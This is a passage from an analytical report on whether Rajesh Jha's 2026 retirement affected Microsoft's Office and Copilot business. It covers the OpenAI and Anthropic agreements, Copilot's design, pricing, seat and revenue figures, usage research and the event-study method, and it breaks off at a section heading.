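If long-serving leaders were retiring all over the company, as the list suggests, Jha's exit needs no special explanation and is not a sign of trouble with Copilot. But a company that loses several experienced people in one year has fewer left to cover for each of them. Most of the seven had little to do with workplace AI, so this second point applies mainly to Jha and Roslansky. They had been responsible for the same products, one reporting directly to the other, and within seven months both had announced that they were leaving.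 Whatever happened to Office after October could therefore reflect Roslansky's absence as well as Jha's.

Microsoft also cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, on 6 July, five days after Jha was due to leave. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* (Endicott, 2026) reports that the vast majority were in Xbox and gaming, so the cuts largely spared Jha's old teams. Microsoft warned employees in *The latest in our company transformation* that other parts of the business would need "similar changes", while it looked for alternatives to eliminating jobs.

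Microsoft had already tried paying people to leave. In the spring, it offered voluntary retirement to US employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) estimated that about 8,750 people were eligible, and Warren noted that many of them worked in the Windows and Office organisations. More than 30% of those eligible accepted, according to Arshad's *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (2026). Based on Bloomberg's estimate, that is at least 2,600 people, all with long experience. These departures may have mattered more to Jha's old group than the loss of any one executive, but Microsoft did not publish how many came from that group.

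The second offer, on 26 October, was much broader. It was open to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, India and the United Kingdom, from entry level up to vice president. They included people in Copilot and in Windows + Devices, teams that had just been through the spring's changes, but not security staff. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Nadella Says AI Is Changing Teams Amid Exit Offer* (2026) stressed that 60,000 is the number of eligible employees, not the number who left. A Microsoft spokesperson expected fewer than 5% to accept, or under 3,000 people. That is close to the number who left in the spring, though this pool was about seven times as large.

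Nadella connected the offer with AI rather than with any change of management. He said in a podcast interview that not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about AI, and that employees who felt stuck in their team could "vote with your feet". His model was the team behind Cowork, the Microsoft 365 agent that Lamanna had helped announce in March. Arshad reports that the team has 11 developers, who direct AI agents that do most of the work. When the interviewer asked whether AI-related layoffs might follow the voluntary exits, Nadella would not rule them out.

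## Microsoft as customer, investor and rival of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Cowork team, which Nadella held up as an example, works on a product that Microsoft based on Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sells a similar product to the same companies. It also rents computers from Microsoft, which owns some of its shares. Microsoft is also a customer, supplier, investor and rival of OpenAI, though to different degrees, and Jha was responsible for only some of these roles.

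### The agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by March 2026, according to *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026). The two companies had replaced their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business. This left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. Microsoft remained the only large cloud company that could sell other software developers access to OpenAI's models, and it could use the models in its own products until 2032.

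OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until a panel of experts agreed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Quartz (2026) defines AGI as AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. That definition is vague, so experts could disagree about when the payments should end.

On 27 April 2026, about six weeks after Jha announced his retirement, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. The terms Microsoft (2026) published removed the AGI condition, so OpenAI will pay the same percentage through 2030 whatever its technology can do, up to an undisclosed total. Quartz reported that a source had told CNBC the rate was still 20%. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* links this change to the "AGI clause" in the original partnership, under which reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights.

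Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, is non-exclusive. OpenAI's products will reach Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange for ending exclusivity, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products on its cloud. Microsoft also kept its 27% stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

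Suppose a bank spends $100 on OpenAI's models. If it buys them directly from OpenAI, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20, unless its payments have reached their cap. If it buys them through Azure, Microsoft no longer owes OpenAI a share of the sale. But the bank can now buy them through Amazon, and then Microsoft gets only its percentage of what OpenAI earns.

The amendment therefore mattered most to Azure, which lost an advantage over other clouds. The amendment did not change how long Microsoft 365 Copilot can use OpenAI's models. The main risk for Office is that another large company could now build a workplace assistant on the same models and sell it from its own cloud.

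OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's biggest customers. Its 2025 accounts, made public by the writer Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which would be nearly $17 billion. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at $10 billion for July to September 2026, but the site labels the article as AI-assisted and the figure needs better confirmation.

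Microsoft's accounts show much less profit from owning part of OpenAI. Its OpenAI investments produced a net gain of $207 million in the same quarter, after a net loss of $3.09 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The stake could still turn out to be worth far more than one quarter's accounts suggest. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, so the stake has no daily market price.

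### The agreement with Anthropic

Microsoft's deal with Anthropic is newer and smaller than its deal with OpenAI. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the Anthropic deal to 18 November 2025. Nvidia, the chipmaker that was the third party to the deal, announced that Anthropic had committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and to contracting for up to 1 gigawatt more. (Companies measure large data centres by the electricity they use.) TechInformed reported that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Azure's business customers could use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI software. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud supplier.

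The investments valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, so $5 billion would have bought roughly 1.4% of it. A year later, Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026), which would make a 1.4% stake worth about $21 billion. Microsoft's actual stake could be smaller, because Anthropic issued many new shares between the two dates and Microsoft had only promised to invest "up to" $5 billion. Webrazzi's *Microsoft, Anthropic yatırımından 3,2 milyar dolarlık kazanç elde etti* (2026) shows that Microsoft did invest some money, since it reported that the company recorded a paper gain of $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter that ended in June 2026.

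The shares probably give Microsoft little control. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to go public, that its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares. The passage doesn't name the partners, but the description fits Microsoft. A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Even an ordinary voting stake of 1% or 2% would not let Microsoft decide what Anthropic builds or whom it competes with.

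The filing gives more detail about Anthropic's payments to Microsoft. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", a phrase that *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes from the filing. That is about 50% more than the $30 billion announced in 2025. The extra gigawatt may explain the difference, but this is only a guess.

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) reports that the minimum applies from November 2026 to June 2033 and calculates that it averages about $6.7 billion a year. Zinner, working from the original version, gives May 2033 as the end date. Anthropic can cancel the whole agreement only if Microsoft breaches it, but it can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The right to drop capacity could matter, because Microsoft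 told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late.

Anthropic's commitment is a useful addition to Azure's business, but both Microsoft and Anthropic could survive losing the deal. It equals nearly 7% of the $677 billion of contracted future revenue that Microsoft reported for the end of September, but only about 5% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google ($121.3 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion) are much larger.

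Microsoft could probably stop buying Claude more easily than Anthropic could stop buying Azure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. If Microsoft has the same freedom, it could move Copilot's work to another model while Anthropic still had to pay for Azure. Switching would be harder for products that Microsoft designed around Claude.

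The table gives the main terms as of late 2026. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment is assumed to still apply because the April amendment did not mention it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ownership | About 27% | Investment of up to $5 billion |
| Cloud spending promised to Microsoft | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to mid-2033 |
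| Share of revenue paid to Microsoft | 20% through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap | None announced |
| Microsoft's access to the models | Licence through 2032 | Buys access as a customer |
| Exclusivity | None since April 2026, though products reach Azure first | None; Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude |

### How Copilot answers a request

If a purchasing manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot what a supplier has promised about delivery dates since June, an AI model can't answer alone because it doesn't have the supplier's emails. Copilot therefore searches the company's messages, files and calendars before it uses a model. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the system that connects the information stored in Microsoft 365, and looks only at material the manager is already allowed to open.

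Copilot combines the manager's question with the most relevant passages, a step engineers call grounding, and sends the longer prompt to a model. The model drafts an answer. Copilot then runs safety and security checks and shows the answer to the manager, usually with links to the emails or documents it draws on.

Most of this is Microsoft's own software. It finds the relevant information and keeps it from people who shouldn't see it, while the outside model reads and writes the text. But the protection is only as good as the customer's existing permissions. If someone accidentally shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm, Copilot may find it for any colleague who asks about pay.

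For ordinary requests, Microsoft's software chooses the model, following the routing design that Kevin Scott described in 2024. Some features let the user choose. The customer's administrators decide which employees get Copilot, whether it can search the web and whether anyone may use Anthropic's models. They can also block Copilot from using documents marked as sensitive.

Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot on 24 September 2025, about nine months before Jha was due to leave. Lamanna, who then worked for Jha, announced that customers could use it in Researcher, an agent that writes long reports from company data and the web, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Days later, Sumit Chauhan's Office team introduced an agent that used Anthropic's models to create Word documents and PowerPoint presentations. OpenAI's models still powered the rest of Copilot.

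At first, a customer's administrator had to switch Claude on, and the customer's data then left Microsoft's systems under Anthropic's own terms. A large company can't use a model without its lawyers' approval, and many legal departments would have wanted to examine this arrangement first. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a "subprocessor", a supplier that handles customers' data under Microsoft's contract. It also turned Claude on by default for most business customers outside the European Union, a few neighbouring countries and the United Kingdom.

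The employer pays Microsoft a fixed monthly price for each Copilot seat, however many questions the employee asks. When Claude answers, Microsoft pays Anthropic for the amount of text processed, as Kahn explained in *Fortune*'s feature on Microsoft. Anthropic then pays whichever cloud company runs the model. In September 2025 that was Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival, so a Copilot customer's money could pass through Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon.

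Microsoft's cost is less clear when a request goes to an OpenAI model. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and can run the models on its own servers, and it has not paid OpenAI a share of its revenue since April. Its main expense for these requests may therefore be the chips and electricity.

### Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026. The user gives it access to a folder on a computer and describes the result they want, such as a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of receipts. Claude plans the steps, opens the files and does the work, asking for guidance when it needs to. Programmers had used similar agents for about a year, but Cowork was for people who don't write code. Its release added to fears that such agents might replace subscription software that companies pay for per user.

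Microsoft followed with Copilot Cowork on 9 March, about two months later and three days before Jha announced his retirement. It does the same kind of work inside Microsoft 365. The main difference is that Claude Cowork began as a program on the user's own computer, while Copilot Cowork runs in Microsoft's cloud and can draw on the employee's email, calendar and shared files.

An employee might ask Copilot Cowork to prepare for a customer meeting. It could look up recent correspondence, collect the sales figures, make a short presentation and propose a time for the team to rehearse. Nadella wrote in his memo of 17 March that products like this carry out tasks with "clear user control points", so the employee would normally approve actions such as sending the rehearsal invitation. An administrator can also apply the company's usual security rules, which is harder with a program that each employee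 installs separately.

Anthropic has a capable agent but doesn't hold the email of most large companies. Microsoft has the data, the permissions and the existing contracts, but it evidently had no equivalent agent of its own that it preferred to use. Jha's group, and Lamanna's part of it in particular, worked fast to adapt Anthropic's technology within two months. Using that technology was also a sign that Microsoft depended on Anthropic, which decides what its agent will be able to do next and could give improvements to its own customers first.

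Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork compete for some of the same budgets, though a company could buy both. Anthropic earns money from either product, because Copilot Cowork uses its model, but Microsoft gets nothing directly from a sale of Claude Cowork. Anthropic owes the Azure minimum regardless of that sale, and one more customer would raise the value of Microsoft's shares in Anthropic only slightly. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to sell Copilot Cowork, even though it has to pay Anthropic for part of it.

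### Selling directly to office workers

Both suppliers had been selling to Microsoft's customers long before Cowork. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large companies, in August 2023, before Microsoft put its own workplace assistant on general sale. In July 2025 OpenAI added an agent that can make spreadsheets and presentations that users can open in Excel or PowerPoint. It has also let business customers connect ChatGPT to their files in SharePoint and their email in Outlook.

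Anthropic also began selling a version of Claude for large companies, in September 2024, and a year later Claude could create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude for Excel, which opens in a panel next to a spreadsheet and can explain formulas, correct errors or build a financial model. It added a version for PowerPoint in February 2026. Anthropic also released a connector that lets Claude search a company's Microsoft 365 data. Access to that data had been one of Copilot's main advantages.

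Tools of this kind threaten Microsoft in two ways. Claude for Excel requires Excel, so a customer who buys it still needs Office, and Microsoft risks losing only the sale of Copilot. An agent that produces the finished report could do more damage over time. If employees rarely open Word themselves, or if agents do the work of several people, the employer may pay for fewer Microsoft 365 subscriptions. Those subscriptions are a much larger business than Copilot, and every paid seat of Microsoft 365 Copilot requires one.

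Microsoft recovers part of what it loses when a customer leaves for OpenAI. If a company cancels a $30-a-month Copilot seat and spends the same amount on ChatGPT, Microsoft loses $30 in sales but receives $6 from OpenAI through the revenue share, until the cap is reached. Microsoft also no longer has to pay for answering that employee's questions, and OpenAI may spend some of the remaining $24 on Azure. Microsoft gets no comparable return if the company switches to Claude. On these terms alone, Anthropic is the more dangerous rival in office software, even though Microsoft has far more money invested in OpenAI.

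Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That total covers everything Anthropic sells, including tools for programmers and access to its models for Microsoft and other companies, so it doesn't measure how many office workers chose Claude over Copilot. Some of the growth may even have come from Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models in Copilot.

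### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft can reduce its dependence on both suppliers by building its own models. Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI (MAI), had released a few before 2026, including MAI-1-preview, a language model it began testing publicly in August 2025. The agreement with OpenAI that October allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

In the memos that Microsoft published on 17 March 2026, Nadella and Suleyman both argued that these models would reduce the cost of running AI products for customers, which they called COGS (cost of goods sold). Suleyman wrote that the savings were "necessary to be able to serve AI workloads at the immense scale required". He also promised world-class models over the next five years, including versions tuned for business customers.

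The argument makes sense for a product with a fixed monthly price. In an invented example, a seat sells for $30 a month, a simple question costs Microsoft 2 cents and a long agent task costs $1. An employee who asks 200 questions in a month costs Microsoft $4, leaving $26 for other costs. A colleague who also gives an agent 40 long tasks costs $44, so Microsoft loses $14 on the heavier user. If an in-house model could do each long task for 40 cents, the second employee would cost $20 and the seat would be profitable.

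The saving isn't guaranteed. Training a competitive model is expensive, and Microsoft has to spend the money before any customer uses the model. A cheap model that makes more mistakes may also lose customers or need several attempts at the same task. Microsoft gains most from using its own models for common, fairly easy requests, where small savings add up. It can keep sending difficult work to Claude or GPT, so better in-house models wouldn't necessarily end the partnerships.

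Microsoft presented seven MAI models at its Build conference in early June, according to *Anthropic's $965B IPO Filing, Microsoft Declares Independence* (risenshine63, 2026), a post on a personal blog. They included MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers), and MAI-Code-1 for programmers. The post overstates the change by calling it an "independence declaration", because five weeks earlier Microsoft had reaffirmed a licence to OpenAI's models that lasts until 2032. It is unclear how much of Microsoft 365 Copilot's work the MAI models do, so there's no way to tell whether they have lowered the cost of a seat.

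### What depended on the head of Office

Jha was probably not central to the agreements. Nadella and Scott appear to have managed the OpenAI partnership, and Anthropic's spending commitment is for Azure, which Guthrie runs. Nadella wrote that he and Suleyman had been working towards the plan for in-house models "for some time". Jha may have advised on any of this, but none of it seems to have depended on the head of Office, and the obligations didn't change when he left.

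Jha's group was much more involved in how Microsoft used the models. Its managers put Claude into Researcher, the Office agent and then Copilot Cowork, and its engineers built much of the software that feeds company data to a model and limits what an employee can see. A supplier can't do this work for Microsoft. A weak successor could also do the most harm here, by choosing the wrong model or letting a rival's add-in become better than Copilot inside Excel.

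Jha's group started using Claude in September 2025, two months before Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic. The Office engineers' experience may have helped persuade Nadella, but the timing doesn't prove it. GitHub, a Microsoft service for programmers that Jha didn't run, had offered Claude since October 2024, and Azure had its own reasons to want a customer that would spend $30 billion. Nadella could equally have decided to work more closely with Anthropic first and then told Jha to begin with Copilot.

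Lamanna is the member of Jha's group whom the public record most clearly links to Microsoft's use of Claude. He announced Claude's arrival in Copilot and helped announce Copilot Cowork. He stayed at Microsoft, and by October 2026 he ran most of its workplace software. But Jha's departure removed a senior advocate for Office in arguments over which model to use. If Suleyman wanted Copilot to switch to a cheaper MAI model and the Office engineers thought Claude did the job better, Jha could take their case to Nadella with a decade of experience running Office. That job now falls to Lamanna and Andreou, who became executive vice presidents only in March.

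## Sales, paid seats and use of Copilot before and after

If losing Jha hurt Microsoft, the damage should eventually show in sales of his group's products. October to December 2025 is a convenient baseline because it was the last full quarter before he announced his retirement.

### The size of the business

Microsoft's filing for that quarter allows a rough estimate of the revenue from Jha's group. Microsoft reported that revenue from Microsoft 365 and Office sold to organisations rose by $3.4 billion, or 16%, which implies an increase from about $21 billion to about $25 billion. That revenue was roughly 30% of the company's total of $81.3 billion. It includes some traditional licences as well as the subscriptions, which Microsoft calls Microsoft 365 commercial cloud and which grew by 17%.

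A similar calculation gives about $4 billion for Windows and Devices, or 5% of revenue, and a little over $2 billion each for home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and for Dynamics. Together these products brought in around $33 billion, or about 40% of Microsoft's revenue. That total is probably a little too high for Jha's group, because the Microsoft 365 figure includes security software that other executives ran. Most of the money came from products that existed long before Copilot.

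On 28 January 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats, compared with more than 450 million for Microsoft 365 as a whole. Foley (2026) notes that the company had never released the Copilot figure before. The figure excludes consumer subscriptions and people who use only Copilot Chat, a more limited assistant that Microsoft 365 customers can use without a Copilot seat.

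At the list price of $30 a month, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Microsoft's revenue. The true figure must be lower, because large buyers get discounts. Raising the price of ordinary Microsoft 365 subscriptions may have been worth more. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats*, from Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, estimates that the increases planned for mid-2026 would add about $10 billion in revenue.

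### The next three quarters

The growth rates below compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. They come from Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* and *FY27 Q1*, except the September figure for Microsoft 365 seats, which comes from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call with investors. The constant-currency column removes the effect of exchange-rate changes.

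| Quarter ending | Jha's position | Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue | Same, constant currency | Microsoft 365 paid seats | Paid Copilot seats | Windows and Devices revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | In charge | +17% | +14% | +6% | 15 million | +1% |
| March 2026 | Announced his retirement | +19% | +15% | +6% | Over 20 million | −2% |
| June 2026 | Last quarter in charge | +14% | +14% | +6% | Over 30 million | −7% |
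| September 2026 | Gone | +17% | +18% | +5% | Not published | −22% |

In constant currency, subscription revenue grew at a nearly steady rate while Jha was there. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* shows growth of 15% or 16% in each of the five quarters before the table begins. Growth was 14% in the June 2026 quarter because Microsoft had recorded an unusually large amount of revenue up front a year earlier. Without that effect, it was 16%.

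The jump to 18% in September is harder to interpret because Microsoft had changed what it counts. In early September it replaced its three reporting segments with two, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". Nadella told analysts the new structure would "mirror how the business is operating", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting*. The Next Web reported that Microsoft removed several products from the Azure line at the same time, including GitHub's cloud services and the Security Copilot assistant.

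Microsoft now seems to count at least some of GitHub's revenue in Microsoft 365 commercial cloud, since AlphaSense lists strong use of GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, among the reasons that line beat expectations. In July, before the change, Amy Hood had forecast growth of about 15% in constant currency for the September quarter. Growth was three points higher, and some of the difference probably came from GitHub Copilot, which Jha never ran.

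AlphaSense also says that Microsoft did worse than expected at selling E3, a mid-priced version of Microsoft 365 for large companies, and some separately sold products. The headline figure doesn't show this weakness, which is the closest thing in the September results to a sign of trouble in Jha's old business. But AlphaSense describes it as a problem of sales execution, and the sales force reported to Judson Althoff both before and after Jha left.

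Copilot's seat count doubled in six months. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 20 million seats in April, including 740,000 at the consulting firm Accenture, its largest Copilot customer so far. In July Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million, over 6% of Microsoft 365 seats. New buyers included NHS England, with 505,000 clinicians and other staff, and the accounting firm KPMG, with 276,000. Several of the biggest customers, including Accenture and KPMG, also earn money by helping other companies install Microsoft's products, so their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than a bank's or a hospital's.

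The fast growth came after Jha said he was leaving but before he left. It also came in the June quarter, when Microsoft signs more multi-year contracts than in any other quarter.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot on its October call, the first to cover a quarter without Jha. The company might have been avoiding a disappointing number, or it might have wanted investors to focus on usage charges. It still published a seat count for Microsoft 365 as a whole, which *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts at 470 million paid seats.

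Windows did much worse than Office. Sales of Windows and Devices fell by 22% in the September quarter, partly because many people had bought new computers a year earlier, when Microsoft was about to end support for Windows 10. Memory chips had also become more expensive, and computer makers had built up large stocks. In July, Hood had forecast a fall of this size.

### E7 and the trouble with charging by the seat

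In the spring of 2026 Microsoft began selling Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription that costs $99 per user per month. It includes E5 (the Microsoft 365 package with the most security features), Copilot, and two tools for administrators, Entra and Agent 365. Entra controls who can sign in and what they can open. Agent 365 keeps a register of a company's AI agents and applies the company's rules to them.

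By late July, about two months after the launch, hundreds of large customers had bought millions of seats. The accounting firm EY bought 400,000, which would cost $475 million a year at the list price, though a customer of that size surely pays less. Microsoft probably counts each E7 seat as a Copilot seat too, so the bundle may explain a good part of the ten million Copilot seats the company added between March and June. Some of those customers may have wanted E7 mainly for its security tools.

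E7 raises the price of a seat at a time when AI agents may reduce the number of seats a company needs. Suppose an insurer buys E7 for 200 employees who answer customers' questions. Microsoft receives $19,800 a month at list price. If agents take over half the work and the insurer keeps 100 of these employees, Microsoft receives $9,900 a month. To make up the difference, Microsoft would have to charge another $9,900 a month for the agents' work, and it would also have to pay for the computing they use.

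This had not happened on a large scale by the autumn of 2026. Microsoft 365 still had more paid seats than a year earlier. Growth had slowed from 8% in the September 2024 quarter to 5% two years later, but most of the slowdown came before Jha announced his retirement. It may have slowed because many large companies had few employees left without a subscription. Most of the new seats were for small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop and factory staff, and brought in less money per person.

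Dynamics 365, Lamanna's business software, had more trouble. Hood said in April customers were renewing less because they were choosing between ordinary seats and a mix of seats and usage charges. Revenue growth then fell from 22% in the March quarter to 13% in the June quarter. Hood partly attributed this to a strong quarter a year earlier, and also said customers were taking longer to decide on software for managing sales and customer service.

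Microsoft responded by charging for credits on top of the seat price when customers use Copilot for heavier work, such as the long tasks that Copilot Cowork carries out. Usage charges for Cowork began in July 2026, the month Jha was due to leave. This reduces the problem of heavy users who cost Microsoft more than the fixed price of a seat. GitHub Copilot had switched to usage charges in June, and Microsoft reported that profit margins improved afterwards.

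Usage charges make employers' bills harder to predict. On 1 December Microsoft turned them on by default for its small-business Copilot licences, with a limit of 4,000 credits per employee per month. Resellers can change the limit or set it to zero. Nadella said he did not want customers "token-maxxing", or using as much AI as possible whether or not it helps. The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the September quarter, but Microsoft did not say how many there were. Hood expected office customers to accept usage charges more slowly than programmers had.

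### How much employees use Copilot

An employer may pay for a Copilot seat that the employee doesn't use. Nadella gave impressive usage figures on every call, but most were growth rates without a starting number. For example, daily users of Microsoft 365 Copilot rose tenfold in the year to December 2025, which could mean from 100,000 to 1 million or from 1 million to 10 million.

Copilot's daily users rose by nearly 50% between the June and September quarters, but some of that growth may only reflect sales. The number of paid seats had risen by about 50% in the previous quarter, so companies may have been handing out seats they had already bought, while each person used Copilot about as often as before. Conversations per user, which nearly doubled in the year to June 2026, are better evidence of a change in habits.

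Nadella also said that people engaged with Copilot each week about as much as with Outlook and Teams. He didn't define engagement, and employers often give Copilot seats to the people they expect to use it most. Microsoft counts a company as having "high usage" if more than 80% of its users are active in a month, and someone who opens Copilot once a month could count as active. None of these figures shows which assistant employees choose when they also have ChatGPT or Claude.

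*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of what Copilot does for the people who have it. In this six-month field experiment, 7,137 office workers at 66 companies were randomly assigned to get Microsoft 365 Copilot or go without it. Random assignment matters because keen employees usually adopt a new tool first, and they might have worked differently from their colleagues anyway.

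About 80% of the workers who got Copilot used it. In the second half of the experiment, those users spent about two hours less on email each week and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or type of tasks people did. Several of them worked for Microsoft, so the study isn't fully independent, but a company that wanted only good publicity probably wouldn't have reported that people's tasks stayed the same.

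Two hours a week is eight to nine hours a month, so a $30-a-month seat costs an employer about $3.50 for each hour saved. That is cheap if employees use the time for something valuable, but hard to justify at renewal if the employer can't see any extra work. The experiment tested an early version of Copilot that, unlike Cowork, could not carry out long tasks, so the benefit may have been greater by 2026.

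Nadella gave investors a larger figure in July, saying that a trial at NHS England had saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, or more than three and a half hours in a five-day week. That figure isn't directly comparable with the email result because it covers the whole working day. If NHS employees estimated their own savings, as people often do in workplace trials, it also deserves less weight than a figure from a randomised experiment.

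### The overhaul of September 2026

In late September Microsoft released the new version of Copilot that Nadella had promised in July, when he called it a "super app". It combined Copilot's tools with Office in one app for both companies and consumers. Besides Chat and Cowork, the tools included Code, for writing software, and Autopilots, which are agents that work for long periods without waiting for instructions. An employee could ask about last month's sales in Chat, use Cowork to turn the answer into a presentation and set an Autopilot to watch for new figures.

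Much of the overhaul made these functions easier to find and use together, since Microsoft had been selling them as they became ready. The overhaul was also the first big result of the March merger of the two Copilots, and it came after Andreou had been in charge of the design for only about six months.

Nadella described a warm reception on the October call, saying that user satisfaction had risen by nearly 20% over the quarter to its highest level yet. The number of automated tasks had nearly doubled since July, and about 90% of requests used automatic model selection. But the overhaul came out about a week before the quarter ended, so these figures mostly reflect the older product. They are better evidence that Copilot had been improving for some time, as Microsoft had reported in July that satisfaction had doubled in three quarters.

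Microsoft will not report results for the first full quarter with the new app until early 2027. Hood forecast that Microsoft 365 commercial cloud revenue would grow by about 19% in constant currency that quarter, so she did not expect a slowdown after Jha and Roslansky left.

### Why the comparison can't isolate Jha's effect

Too much else changed in 2026 for a simple before-and-after comparison to show the effect of Jha's retirement. Dillon and colleagues could compare workers with and without Copilot in the same months, but no such comparison is possible for Jha's departure.

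Microsoft's contracts are one reason. At the end of June it had $678 billion of contracted future revenue. These contracts ran for an average of 2.3 years, and Microsoft expected to record only about 30% of the total in the next 12 months. OpenAI's orders for computing make up a large part of that sum, so the average contract length for Office customers may differ. But a company that signed for several years of Microsoft 365 in June would keep paying in September even if it thought the new managers were doing a bad job.

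Products also take time to earn money. Jha's group announced Copilot Cowork in March, but Microsoft put it on general sale only in June and began charging for usage in July. Revenue from those charges appears only in the period after Jha, although people who worked for him built the product. The effects of a bad decision made in July could take just as long to appear in the results.

Microsoft's prices changed at almost the same time as its management. Increases on ordinary subscriptions were due in the middle of the year, just as E7 was gaining its first customers and usage charges were starting. All three would tend to raise revenue after Jha left, whoever was in charge. Microsoft also spent more on advertising Copilot in early 2026 and kept replacing the AI models inside it, which could make Copilot better regardless of who ran Office.

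Comparing sales before and after a change of executive can mislead. Windows and Surface sales fell by 22% in the September quarter, even though Pavan Davuluri ran both throughout the year. Teams and the core services of Microsoft 365 had moved to new managers in May, and Microsoft 365 revenue grew faster than before. Demand for computers and the terms of existing contracts probably affected sales far more than any change of executive did.

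The results rule out a sudden collapse but not a smaller loss, because one percentage point of growth in Microsoft 365 is worth only a little over $200 million a quarter, and the change in what Microsoft counts could easily hide that much. If Jha's successors make worse decisions about Copilot than he would have made, the clearest evidence may come when the customers who signed up in 2026 decide whether to renew, which for many will be in 2028 or later.

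## What share prices and research on executive departures can show

A company's share price depends on the profits that investors expect it to make. Investors who thought Microsoft would do worse without Jha could have sold their shares within minutes of reading the memos, rather than waiting until 2028.

### How an event study works

Economists call the standard way of measuring such a reaction an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to 1933, when James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and counted how many of the share prices went up (57) and how many went down (26). A simple count like this can mislead, because most shares fall on a day when the whole market falls. Since the late 1960s, researchers have usually subtracted the market's movement first and called what remains the abnormal return:

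**abnormal return = the share's return − (alpha + beta × the market's return)**

The share's return is the percentage change in its price over the day. The market's return is the same figure for a broad index, here the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Beta measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall by 1.5% when the market falls by 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. It is normally tiny, because even 0.04% a day adds up to about 10% a year.

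The part in brackets is an estimate of the return the share would have had without the news. Researchers usually estimate alpha and beta from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the event, so that the event can't influence them. They also choose an event window, the days on which they look for a reaction. MacKinlay notes that this often includes the day after the announcement, in case the news came out after the market closed.

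News of Jha's retirement came out while the market was open. A copy of the Reuters report by Singh carries the time 10:58 AM on 12 March, which left at least two hours of trading in New York even if that is Pacific time. A window of 12 and 13 March therefore gives investors the rest of that day and all of the next to react.

### The result for Microsoft

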